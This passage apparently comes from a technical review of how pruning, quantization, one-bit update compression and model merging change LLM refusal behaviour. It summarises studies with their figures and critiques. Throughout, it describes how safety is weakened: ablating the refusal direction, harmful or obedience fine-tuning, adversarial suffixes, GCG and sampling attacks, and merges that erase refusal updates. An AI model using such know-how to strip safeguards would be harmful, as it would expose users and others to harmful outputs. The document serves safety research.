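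Pruning 20% of the attention weights was milder than the other treatments, because attention holds about a third of the weights in Llama-2's blocks and the cut therefore removes only about 7% of the total. Pruning the MLP layers, or all layers equally, helped less than pruning attention.

Incoherent output can't explain the gain. A judge model classified each reply as refused, incomplete or correct, and Hasan and colleagues counted the incomplete ones as successful jailbreaks. Garbled replies would therefore have made the pruned models look less safe. At 20% pruning, Llama-2's score on the MMLU knowledge test also fell only from 48.3 to 47.5.

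Over-refusal remains a possible explanation, because none of the benchmarks used to check the pruned models contained harmless requests written like jailbreaks. The paper's own analysis of Llama-2 gives evidence for and against it. In the pruned model, the words of the harmful task attended more to one another and less to the surrounding template, which suggests that the model was better at identifying the harm. But the templates also had higher perplexity under the pruned model, meaning that they were less predictable to it. A model that refuses unusual text would also refuse unusual but harmless prompts, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B did.

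Two further tests add little support. When Hasan and colleagues put requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, into the same templates, Llama-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning, 5,706 at 20% pruning and 5,695 at 30%. They tested GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply, on only ten requests. Four attacks succeeded on the original model, none at 30% and four at 40%. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the difference at 30%, but Fisher's exact test, which suits samples this small, gives about 0.09. They also compared four levels of pruning, which makes a chance difference at one of them more likely.

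Other apparent safety gains occur because the pruned model can no longer write coherently. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used four methods to prune the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and the fine-tuned Tülu 2, at pruning levels from 10% to 60%. As magnitude pruning increased, the measured toxicity of Llama-2 13B's text dropped almost to zero, because the classifier rated largely incoherent text as harmless. On multiple-choice questions about social groups, which don't require fluent writing, bias mostly stayed the same or increased.

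Xu, Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the order of pruning and fine-tuning matters by removing half the weights of Llama-2 7B either before or after SFT on Tülu 2's data. The unpruned fine-tuned model scored 5.93 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Models pruned before SFT scored 5.03 to 5.25, and models pruned after it scored 2.14 to 4.12. On one set of prompts meant to provoke hate speech, 0.10% of the unpruned model's replies were toxic, compared with 0.05% to 0.10% for models pruned before SFT and 0.05% to 0.75% for those pruned after it. These toxicity rates are tiny, and they don't measure refusal. The conversation scores fit the account above, in which a model that trains after pruning keeps its whole update and can adapt to the missing weights.

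Pruning can raise refusal when it targets unsafe behaviour. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that such pruning raised the refusal rate on one set of prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned model gave lower probability to the opening tokens of unsafe replies and higher probability to stock refusals. This result doesn't predict how ordinary pruning will affect refusal, because ordinary pruning chooses weights for their size or their effect on general text.

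### The refusal direction and the calibration text

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the cause inside the models. They pruned half the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and quantized the same models with AWQ and an 8-bit method. In each version, they computed a candidate refusal direction at every layer and several token positions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best. A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model they tested. Removing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

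Quantization barely changed the direction, which kept a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.99. Pruning changed it more. The table also shows how many of 100 AdvBench requests each pruned model answered, with and without an adversarial suffix, a string of text designed to defeat refusal.

| Model | Calibration text | Similarity to original direction | Plain requests answered | Answered with a suffix |
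|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unpruned | – | – | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2, Wanda | Harmful requests and refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2, Wanda | Ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2, magnitude | None | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3, unpruned | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3, Wanda | Harmful requests and refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3, Wanda | Ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

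Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shift in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. Their numbers don't support this well. In four of the five pruned models, the search selected a different layer or token position from the original, and directions from different places can differ even within one unpruned model. In the fifth, the direction came from the same place and had a similarity of 0.90 to the original. Within each model, the Wanda version calibrated on refusals had the less similar direction but resisted suffixes better. They also measured attack success only in the pruned models. Some of Kadadekar's quantized builds lost many refusals while the direction stayed almost unchanged, which is further evidence that this similarity is a poor guide to behaviour.

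Calibration text seems to matter more. With Wanda at the same sparsity, calibrating on harmful requests and refusals instead of ordinary instructions cut the success of suffix attacks from 24% to 13% in Llama-2 and from 13% to 4% in Llama-3, probably because Wanda then keeps the weights needed for refusals. The benefit may be smaller on other requests, because the calibration prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts.

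After Wanda removed half its weights, Llama-2 answered only one more plain harmful request in 100, even with ordinary calibration text. Wei and colleagues had broken refusal in the same model by removing a selected 3% of its weights, so Wanda must have kept much of that set. Magnitude pruning was far worse, with 60% of requests counted as answered, but Chhabra and Khalili detected refusals by stock phrases, so some of those replies may have been garbled rather than harmful.

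Directly protecting the circuits involved in refusal also helps. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested a pruner that chooses what to remove for each input. At 30% pruning, the model failed to refuse 35.3% of the time, compared with 21.6% when a version of the pruner preserved those circuits.

Chhabra and Khalili's repair strengthens the original refusal direction in one layer of the pruned model. If r is that direction and W is a matrix that writes into the model's activations, the new matrix is

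W(new) = W + α r rᵀ W

The term r rᵀ W is the part of the matrix's output that lies along r. With r scaled to length one, the repair makes that part larger by a factor of 1 + α, and α was 0.01 for the MLP and 0.02 for attention. They report relative reductions, which for Llama-2 correspond to the following changes in requests answered:

| Pruned Llama-2 | Plain requests | With a suffix |
|---|---|---|
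| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 17% → 10% | 13% → 11% |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 17% → 14% | 24% → 14% |
| Magnitude | 60% → 48% | 35% → 30% |

The Llama-3 figures are harder to trust. One is an 18.4% reduction from a rate of 1%, which is impossible if that rate means one request out of 100. Accuracy on five ordinary multiple-choice tests barely changed, but such tests can't reveal over-refusal, which is a serious gap for a method that strengthens the refusal direction.

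### Removing whole blocks

Structured pruning removes whole parts of a network, such as layers or blocks, instead of individual weights. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters by removing the blocks that changed their input least. They removed two of 16 blocks from each of Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B and seven of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B.

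The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. Dhoka and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and averaged the refusal rate on unsafe prompts with the compliance rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses at random scores 0.5 on this measure. Pruning removed 36% to 71% of the models' margin over 0.5, so they became worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, as well as more willing to answer. Before pruning, Qwen refused 51% of the harmless prompts, and its scores imply that this fell to at most 36%.

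These losses were part of a general decline in the models' abilities. All four models kept at most 7% of their scores in mathematics and in calling software tools. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases and didn't check whether the other replies were harmful, so some of those replies may have been incoherent.

After a short round of retraining on data with no safety examples, Qwen refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, compared with 97% and 51% for the original model. Averaging the share of unsafe prompts refused with the share of harmless prompts answered gives almost the same score for both models, so the combined score hides both changes.

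Removing blocks seems to do more harm per weight than removing scattered weights, since Llama-3-8B still refused 96% of plain requests after Wanda removed half its weights. But Dhoka and colleagues tested much smaller models, which may explain some of the difference. Tests by von Rad and colleagues allow a closer comparison. They included two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that NVIDIA had cut to about half size, one by removing layers and the other by narrowing them. These versions kept 86% and 84% of the original's safety score, respectively, while the versions with scattered or 2:4 pruning kept 96% to 101%. NVIDIA had also retrained the smaller models to imitate the larger one, so either the cutting or the retraining could have weakened their safety.

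## Compressing or merging the weight update itself

Pruning and quantization change the pre-trained weights and the fine-tuning update together, so if refusal weakens, it is hard to tell whether damage to the pre-trained weights or to the update caused it. Some methods simplify only the update and leave the pre-trained weights unchanged. Fine-tuning updates tolerate this well, and some keep most of their effect when only the sign of each change remains or when a random 90% of the changes are removed. Merging damages an update more, because averaging two models can shrink it.

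### One bit per weight

A company that serves many fine-tuned versions of one model can save memory by storing the base model once and each update in compressed form. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, keep only the sign of each change, plus one scale α for each matrix:

compressed Δ = α × sign(Δ), where α = average of |Δ|

Suppose four changes are 0.00003, −0.00001, 0.00002 and −0.00006. Their average size is 0.00003, so they compress to 0.00003, −0.00003, 0.00003 and −0.00003. The researchers then adjust the scales until the compressed model's token scores match the fine-tuned model's as closely as possible on 800 short samples of web text.

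The table gives scores before and after compression for three preference-trained models. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10.

| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 45.3 → 45.0 | 22.7 → 20.2 | 6.56 → 6.47 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 52.8 → 51.4 | 47.6 → 48.8 | 7.12 → 7.06 |
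| Zephyr 7B | 55.1 → 58.4 | 34.3 → 31.9 | 7.18 → 7.00 |

Zephyr was preference-tuned with DPO, and the Llama models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In both cases the compressed update is measured from the pre-trained base, so it also includes the much larger changes from SFT. None of the tests measured refusal.

If an update's entries are normally distributed, the one-bit version keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the update along its own direction before any adjustment of the scales. A small DPO update within a large SFT update should keep about the same share. The DPO update reverses the sign of the combined change only in weights that SFT barely changed, but each reversal moves the stored value by 2α, far more than DPO moved the weight. As with the rounding of whole models, these rare large jumps make up on average for the many small changes that are lost.

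Liu, Xiao and colleagues also tried keeping only the 128 strongest directions of Llama 2 7B Chat's update in each matrix, which takes about as much memory as storing one bit per weight. The model's MT-Bench score fell to 5.85, and its GSM8K score fell to 11.8, below the base model's 13.6. General chat ability seems to need many more directions than refusal, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught with one per matrix.

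In another experiment, they quantized Llama 2 7B to 4 or 2 bits and added the one-bit chat update separately, so that rounding the base model could not erase the changes. This is close to a test proposed earlier for unlearning, which was to quantize the original model and then add an unrounded update.

| Llama 2 7B Chat | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 16-bit | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
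| Whole model, GPTQ | 44.9 | 19.5 | 5.90 |
| Whole model, 2-bit QuIP# | 43.7 | 10.8 | 5.37 |
| 16-bit base plus one-bit update | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| GPTQ base plus one-bit update | 42.5 | 19.9 | 6.02 |
| 2-bit QuIP# base plus one-bit update | 42.0 | 9.7 | 4.96 |

Rounding to 2 bits lowered the scores about as much when the update was left out of the rounding as when it was included. Under GPTQ, leaving the update out cut the MT-Bench loss by a third, but the other two tests gave opposite results on which version lost more. Most of the harm to chat ability therefore seems to come from damage to the pre-trained weights, not from erasure of the update. Repeating the experiment on refusal would be a strong test of the erasure hypothesis.

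### When the compressed update is the harmful one

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, started with four chat models that already refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, which weakened refusal in three of them, and then used BitDelta to compress only the weight update from this fine-tuning. For comparison, they also quantized the whole fine-tuned models with GPTQ and an 8-bit method. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5.

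| Model | Before harmful training | After | Whole model quantized (GPTQ / 8-bit) | Later update at one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.10 | 3.34 | 3.34 / 3.35 | 1.13 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.01 | 3.69 | 3.76 / 3.69 | 1.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.87 | 4.68 | 4.72 / 4.68 | 4.20 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.88 | 1.95 | 2.02 / 1.93 | 1.92 |

In the Llama models, one-bit compression restored most of the original safety. The attack success rate of the 7-billion-parameter model had risen from 0% to 24%, and compression lowered it to 2%. The success rates are less trustworthy than the scores. The paper counts a reply as a success if it scores above 3, so the 26% success rate reported for the 13-billion-parameter model allows an average score of at most 3.52, but the reported average is 3.69.

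In this study, the safety training was part of the uncompressed base model, and the update that lost its effect was harmful. The result therefore doesn't show that compression preserves safety updates, as the title could suggest. If an update that *added* refusals lost its effect in the same way, the model would become less safe.

Compression preserved more of the effect of fine-tuning when Liu, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on ordinary instructions instead. The model's accuracy on trivia questions rose from 48.2% to 63.9%, and the one-bit version scored 57.6%, keeping 60% of the gain. The harmful training's effect on refusal may have vanished because refusal is closer to a yes-or-no decision, so a weakened update may no longer push a firmly refusing model into complying. This explanation also fits the result for Mistral, which had been the least safe model before the harmful training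 and which compression helped least.

Quantizing the whole model had almost no effect on harmfulness. This is modest evidence against the hypothesis that rounding tends to erase small, recent updates, because such erasure should have removed some of the harmful training and restored refusals.

### Deleting changes at random

Drop-and-rescale (DARE) keeps each change in an update with probability p, sets the rest to zero, and divides the survivors by p. At p = 0.1, a change of 0.00003 has a one in ten chance of becoming 0.0003 and otherwise disappears. Its expected value is still 0.00003, but it now has a random error with variance

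((1 − p) / p) × Δ²

The errors in different weights are independent, so they don't work together as the original changes did. They affect the model like an update with the same sizes but random signs. Shiromani defines sign leverage as the effect of the real update divided by the effect of that scrambled one. Dividing the effect of the errors by the effect of the update gives

relative damage = (1 − p) / (p × sign leverage)

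A relative damage of 1 means that thinning changed the fine-tuned model's predictions as much as fine-tuning had changed the original model's. The table shows the formula's results for the typical sign leverage that Shiromani measured at each training stage.

| Stage | Relative displacement | Sign leverage | Damage, half kept | Damage, 10% kept | Damage, 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15–0.16 | 3.2 | 0.31 | 2.8 | 31 |
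| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.0006–0.0015 | 616 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO | 0.0007–0.0011 | 408 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.24 |
| DPO | 0.0004–0.0014 | 1,702 | 0.0006 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

At p = 0.1, the calculation gives 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,702) ≈ 0.005 for DPO and 0.9 / (0.1 × 3.2) ≈ 2.8 for SFT. A typical DPO update could therefore lose 90% of its changes and still have almost the same effect on the model's predictions, while the same loss would ruin a large SFT update. To limit the damage to 5%, DARE would have to keep about 86% of the SFT changes but only 1.2% of the DPO changes.

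Shiromani tested the law on six released updates. Thinning OLMo 2's reinforcement learning update to 50%, 10% and 1% caused damage of 0.2%, 2.0% and 22%, close to the predicted 0.2%, 1.9% and 21%. The measured damage was within a factor of 2.1 of the prediction whenever the prediction was below about 0.5. The law breaks down above about 1, so the figures of 2.8 and 31 for SFT mean only that the update has failed.

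The smallest updates in the table tolerate thinning by far the best, so a small update isn't necessarily fragile. DPO updates tolerate it because many small changes push the output the same way, so a random tenth of them, scaled up tenfold, still pushes it about equally far. Small size alone wouldn't protect them, since a tiny update with random signs would have a sign leverage of about 1 and a damage of 9 at p = 0.1.

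DARE needs the rescaling because, without it, the update's component along its original direction would shrink to a tenth of its size. Ordinary pruning doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so DARE's success is no reason to expect refusal to survive ordinary pruning.

The law also helps explain why BitDelta works on updates dominated by SFT. For a normally distributed update, raising the scale to make up for the lost 36% leaves a one-bit error about as large as the error from DARE when it keeps 64% of the changes. If the one-bit errors behave like random ones, the formula then predicts damage of about 0.18 for an update with a sign leverage of 3.2.

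Shiromani measured predictions on general text, not refusals. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used DARE to remove part of a LoRA update that had trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse more. The update had raised the refusal rate from 87% to 99% on AdvBench and from 81% to 91% on a set of jailbreak prompts. After DARE, the rates were 99% and 89%, so nearly all of the gain survived.

They report a similar result for full fine-tuning, where thinning left both refusal rates unchanged. But the thinned and unthinned models in that experiment have identical scores on six of the seven tests, including programming and mathematics. That is unlikely for two different sets of weights and may be a copying error, so the LoRA result is better evidence.

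### What averaging does to a safety update

Let W₀ be a base model, S the update that made it safe, and T the update that taught a second copy of the base another skill. The equal average of the two fine-tuned models is W₀ + ½ S + ½ T, which keeps half of the safety update regardless of its size, sparsity or rank. If k of n models in an equal average contain the same safety update, the average keeps k/n of it.

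When an equal average halves the safety update, the number of refusals lost depends on how much safety training raised each request's refusal margin, the model's score for refusing minus its score for complying. Suppose training raised a request's margin from −2 to +3. If the margin changes in proportion to the update, half the update gives +0.5 and the model still refuses. If training raised the margin from −2 to only +1, half the update gives −0.5 and the model complies. Averaging can therefore remove few refusals after strong safety training, but may remove many after weak training.

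Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, came close to testing this directly. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to refuse jailbreak prompts and another to label medical prompts by how harmful they were, then merged the two with equal weight. They did this once with about 262,000 refusal examples and once with 9,000. Besides plain averaging, they tried TIES, which drops the smallest changes and, where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, keeps the sign with the larger total. They also tried DARE-TIES, which first deletes changes at random.

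| Model | Jailbreaks refused, 262,000 examples | Harmless prompts refused | Jailbreaks refused, 9,000 examples | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained | 88.0% | 26.2% | 77.0% | 30.9% |
| Average with the labelling model | 81.1% | 19.0% | 58.8% | 18.1% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 25.7% | 69.2% | 20.9% |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3% | 27.1% | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The original Gemma model refused 28.7% of the jailbreaks. Measured from that baseline, half of the larger refusal update kept 88% of the gain, and half of the smaller one kept 62%. Averaging halved both updates, but the model with weaker training lost more refusals, as expected from the margin example.

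These merges used no special protection for safety, and they preserved refusal much better than the ability to label harm. Averaging the labelling update with the larger refusal update cut labelling accuracy from 77.0% to 12.7%. That refusal update was four to five times as large as the labelling update in each layer, and Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the larger update dominates the merged model. Refusing is also a coarser behaviour than choosing among four levels of harm, which may help it survive.

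DARE-TIES almost completely removed the smaller refusal update, leaving the model's refusal rates close to the original Gemma's. This is the clearest case in these studies of a merge removing a safety update. The result is consistent with Shiromani's law, which describes thinning a single update. Here the refusal update came from SFT, whose updates tolerate thinning less well, and another update could also override its sign at each weight. The experiment covers one small model and one pair of skills.

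Averaging an instruction-tuned model with its own base also shrinks the safety update, even though the merge adds no second skill. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) varied the base model's share of the mixture from 10% to 90% for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. As that share rose, scores on ToxiGen, a toxicity test, fell and then levelled off near the base models' scores, roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that any such mixture must be at least as safe as the base, but averaging guarantees only that the weights lie between those of the two models, not that the behaviour does.

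### Merging back towards a safe model

Averaging has the opposite effect when both models already contain the safety update. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an aligned model W₀ + S on a new task, adding an update T that weakens refusal. Mixing the result with the aligned model, with a share λ for the fine-tuned one, gives

(1 − λ)(W₀ + S) + λ(W₀ + S + T) = W₀ + S + λT

The whole safety update remains, and only the later change shrinks.

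*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct. After LoRA training on doctor-patient conversations, the model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 30.06% on AdvBench and from 1.22% to 38.85% on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. Merging the fine-tuned model with the original lowered the rates to 0.32% and 4.06% and preserved the improvement on the medical task. The best values of λ were about 0.5 to 0.6.

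Roughly halving the medical update removed 99% of the successful attacks on AdvBench and 90% on HEx-PHI. As with the one-bit harmful update, safety recovered by a much larger proportion than the update shrank. Gemma 2B had lost less of its tendency to refuse, so merging had less to restore. Medical training had raised its attack success rate on AdvBench only from 3.68% to 4.75%, and merging lowered it to 4.55%. On HEx-PHI, training had raised the rate from 3.04% to 7.03%, and merging lowered it to 4.60%, undoing more than half of the rise.

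Plain averaging can also add safety to a specialist model. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that interpolating between a domain update and an alignment update made Llama 3 models for medicine and finance substantially safer, with little or no loss on tests in those fields.

The danger comes from merging in an unsafe model. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024), cited by Choudhary and colleagues, found that one misaligned model can compromise a merge with aligned ones. If the unaligned model only lacked the safety update shared by the others, merging it equally with three aligned models would keep three quarters of that update. A model trained towards compliance does more harm, because the merge also includes a share of an update that works against refusal. According to Farn and colleagues,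 Hammoud's group used safety data to choose how much of each model to include.

### Merging models trained with reinforcement learning

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that sparse updates from reinforcement learning on mathematics are hard to merge, even if they rarely touch the same weights. They merged pairs of models that different developers had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the starting model scored 71.5%.

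| Pair | Parents | Average | Average after dropping 90% of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, first pair | 72.5%, 80.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, second pair | 72.5%, 77.6% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, third pair | 80.1%, 77.6% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| SFT | 71.5%, 45.5% | 71.9% | 72.3% |

Wu and colleagues explain this by noting that the reinforcement learning updates they compared were nearly orthogonal. They infer that each run had found its own shortcut and that averaging the updates disrupts both shortcuts.

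Orthogonality can't be the whole explanation, because refusal survived Choudhary and colleagues' merge even though their two SFT updates were also nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.011). The size of the loss is also puzzling. These averages scored 8 to 11 points below the starting model, even though the average of two orthogonal updates of equal size lies only 71% as far from that model as either parent does. Some of the loss might come from the merged models formatting their answers differently, since the scoring program has to extract the answer from the reply.

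The last column agrees with Shiromani's law for the reinforcement learning pairs. Deleting 90% of each update before averaging changed the MATH scores by less than a point, so the damage came from the averaging. The SFT pair also tolerated the deletion, although the law predicts failure for an SFT update as large as Olmo 3's. These SFT updates may have had higher sign leverage, or the test may not detect the damage.

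Wu and colleagues measured performance on mathematics and code, not refusal. A long calculation can fail at any step, while a refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens, so refusal may well survive merges that ruin mathematical reasoning. The result is still a reason for caution about merging models that learned refusal through reinforcement learning, because in these experiments a merged model could lose far more than half of its parents' gains.

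### Merging methods designed for safety

Zhou and colleagues' method, LSSF, adds back only part of a safety update. They record a layer's outputs while an aligned model processes harmful requests followed by refusals, and find the strongest directions in those outputs. If the columns of U are these directions, the repaired model is

W(fine-tuned) + α × U Uᵀ S

The product U Uᵀ S keeps the part of the safety update whose output lies along those directions and removes the rest. In practice the method also gives the strongest directions extra weight.

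The LSSF paper compares LSSF with RESTA, an earlier method that adds the whole safety update. The results below are for two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one for news and one for medicine. The task score is accuracy for news and similarity to reference answers for medicine.

| Version | AdvBench requests refused, news | Task score, news | AdvBench requests refused, medicine | Task score, medicine |
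|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 4% | 0.86 | 11% | 0.53 |
| With the whole safety update | 51% | 0.69 | 91% | 0.27 |
| With the LSSF part | 100% | 0.85 | 99% | 0.50 |

Across three tasks, two models and three sets of harmful requests, LSSF restored refusal rates to between 93% and 100%. The part of the safety update that LSSF discards seems to have caused most of the loss in other abilities. On the Llama model trained with LoRA to resist jailbreaks, the full update cut an instruction-following score from 81.7 to 45.8, while the part LSSF keeps left it at 82.4 with the same gain in refusal.

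Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety has a low-rank subspace separate from general ability, but Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace that served safety alone. Zhou's experiments don't settle the disagreement, because they include no comparison with an equal number of random directions and no test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The repaired models might therefore refuse more of everything. Refusal also returned gradually as the method kept more directions. At normal strength, it approached 100% only when the kept directions held over 80% of the information, by the paper's entropy measure. With a threshold of 50%, the researchers had to amplify the strongest directions more than 2.5 times to get a similar result. A small set of directions can therefore restore refusal, but partly by amplifying them beyond their strength in the original update.

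Other methods choose which layers or weights to merge. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers to preserve a fine-tuned model's safety, and notes that balancing ability and safety remains difficult in practice. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) criticises the evidence for several such methods, including RESTA and Farn and colleagues' averaging, because their developers tested them on fixed sets of prompts and a narrow range of models or skills. An attacker who adapts to a merged model's refusals could find weaknesses those tests miss.

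## What repair methods show about where refusal is lost

If restoring some of the original weights brings refusal back, the loss probably involved those weights. Retraining is weaker evidence, because a little training can teach refusal from scratch. Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusal by changing only one direction per weight matrix, so a small patch that restores refusal could be compensating for damage spread over the whole model, or teaching new refusals instead of recovering the old ones. The cause of the loss also matters, because some quantization methods train the model on new data as they compress it.

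### Quantization that also trains on new data

*Q-resafe* tested four quantization methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. AWQ rounds the weights without training. AQLM fine-tunes the compressed model, LLM-QAT trains all the weights while simulating low precision, and QLoRA trains a LoRA update on top of a quantized model. The paper ran the three training methods on harmless conversations, on examples that teach total obedience, and on harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

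Llama-2 originally answered 0.3% of harmful requests. The table shows its attack success rate afterwards, with a 16-bit model trained on the same data for comparison.

| Version | Harmless data, 8-bit | Harmless data, 4-bit | 10 obedience examples, 4-bit | 10 harmful examples, 4-bit | 100 harmful examples, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% | 93.8% |
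| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% | 95.7% |
| 16-bit model, same data | – | – | 68.2% | 50.0% | 80.3% |

Most of the damage from the harmful and obedience examples occurred without quantization. The obedience examples raised the 16-bit model's rate by 68 points, and the 4-bit methods added 7 to 15 more. With ten harmful examples, the 4-bit methods added 21 to 35 points, but some of that may come from differences in how the methods train the model.

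The study gives no 16-bit result for harmless data. But going from 8 bits to 4 added only 0.6 to 1.8 points, even though it makes the quantization step about 17 times as wide, so training probably caused most of this loss too. Wei and colleagues had raised the same model's rate to 91% by fine-tuning it on 50 ordinary examples, without quantization. Rounding seems to matter more below 4 bits, since the three methods reached 37% to 82% on harmless data at 2 bits.

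### Plain rounding in the same study

The AWQ result looks dramatic because *Q-resafe* sets a rate of 42.4% at 4 bits against the original 0.3%. But the 42.4% comes from an attack that varies the sampling settings, and the 0.3% does not. The study also ran the attack on the 16-bit models, which is the fair comparison. These are averages over its six sampling settings:

| Model | 16-bit | AWQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | 4-bit, with selected weights kept at 16 bits |
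|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.6% | 34.6% | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 9.7% | 15.8% | 15.9% | 10.3% |

AWQ raised attack success by about 12 points in Llama and 6 in Gemma. These increases are hard to attribute to rounding, because 8-bit AWQ raised attack success nearly as much as 4-bit AWQ despite a far smaller rounding error. Something else may have differed between the 16-bit and AWQ versions, such as the software that ran them.

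Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, ran a similar attack on the same Gemma model with 300 requests. The attack succeeded 9.3% of the time at 16 bits and 8.7% with 4-bit AWQ. The requests and judge differed from those in *Q-resafe*, but the contrasting result is another reason to doubt that AWQ reliably weakens this model's refusals.

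### Putting original weights back

The last column of the table shows the most informative repair in *Q-resafe*, because it involved no new training. The researchers ranked the weights of the 16-bit model by

importance = |weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight|

They kept the most important weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest. This removed nearly all of the extra successful attacks.

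The repair kept a lot of weights. The study's default share is 60%, and if that applied here, the average storage was

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

That is more than an ordinary 8-bit copy needs. Keeping a random 60% of the weights unrounded would also have removed much of the rounding error. Under the first-order approximation that fitted Kaya's results, about 40% of the shift in refusal would then remain on average. Only 3% remained in Llama and about 10% in Gemma, so the selected weights seem to have mattered more than average. The study didn't test a random selection, which would have shown whether they did.

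Restoring a weight brings back both its pre-trained value and its safety update, so the repair can't show whether rounding had erased the update or damaged the weights the update depends on.

Al Hakim and colleagues used a similar repair, called Critical Weight Protection, but tried to leave out weights that matter for everything. Their safety score for each weight is

score = sensitivity on harmful requests − β × sensitivity on ordinary instructions

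Sensitivity is the average squared slope of the loss, and β was 1 in the main tests. They added a similar score for fairness, kept the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4 bits with AWQ. They tested 315 unsafe prompts in each of three languages. The table shows the share of safe replies from the original model, the AWQ model and the protected model, in that order.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
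|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 92.9 → 93.7 → 92.5% | 50.9 → 45.3 → 54.5% | 57.1 → 56.0 → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3 → 80.6 → 90.3% | 15.2 → 9.6 → 66.1% | 31.9 → 24.7 → 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1 → 87.7 → 88.6% | 81.3 → 80.2 → 90.1% | 81.4 → 77.6 → 89.1% |

In English, AWQ did little harm, so there was little to repair. In Korean and Arabic, every protected model scored higher than its 16-bit original. Restoring original values can't by itself explain these gains, because it can't recover more than the model had lost. For Gemma and Qwen, remaining rounding error that happened to increase refusal could explain the excess of 4 to 9 points, as in some of Kaya's builds.

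Llama's gains of 51 and 57 points over the original need another explanation. The judge labeled 58% of the original Llama's Korean replies "invalid", meaning nonsensical or irrelevant, and another 26% unsafe. Even if every unsafe reply had become safe, the share of safe replies would have reached only 41.6%, so at least 24 points of the gain came from replies that had been invalid. The same calculation for Arabic gives at least 35 points. Rounding 40% of the weights is unlikely to have made Llama so much more coherent in Korean and Arabic than it was at full precision. A change in how the researchers prompted or ran the model seems more likely, and these two results shouldn't count as recovered refusals.

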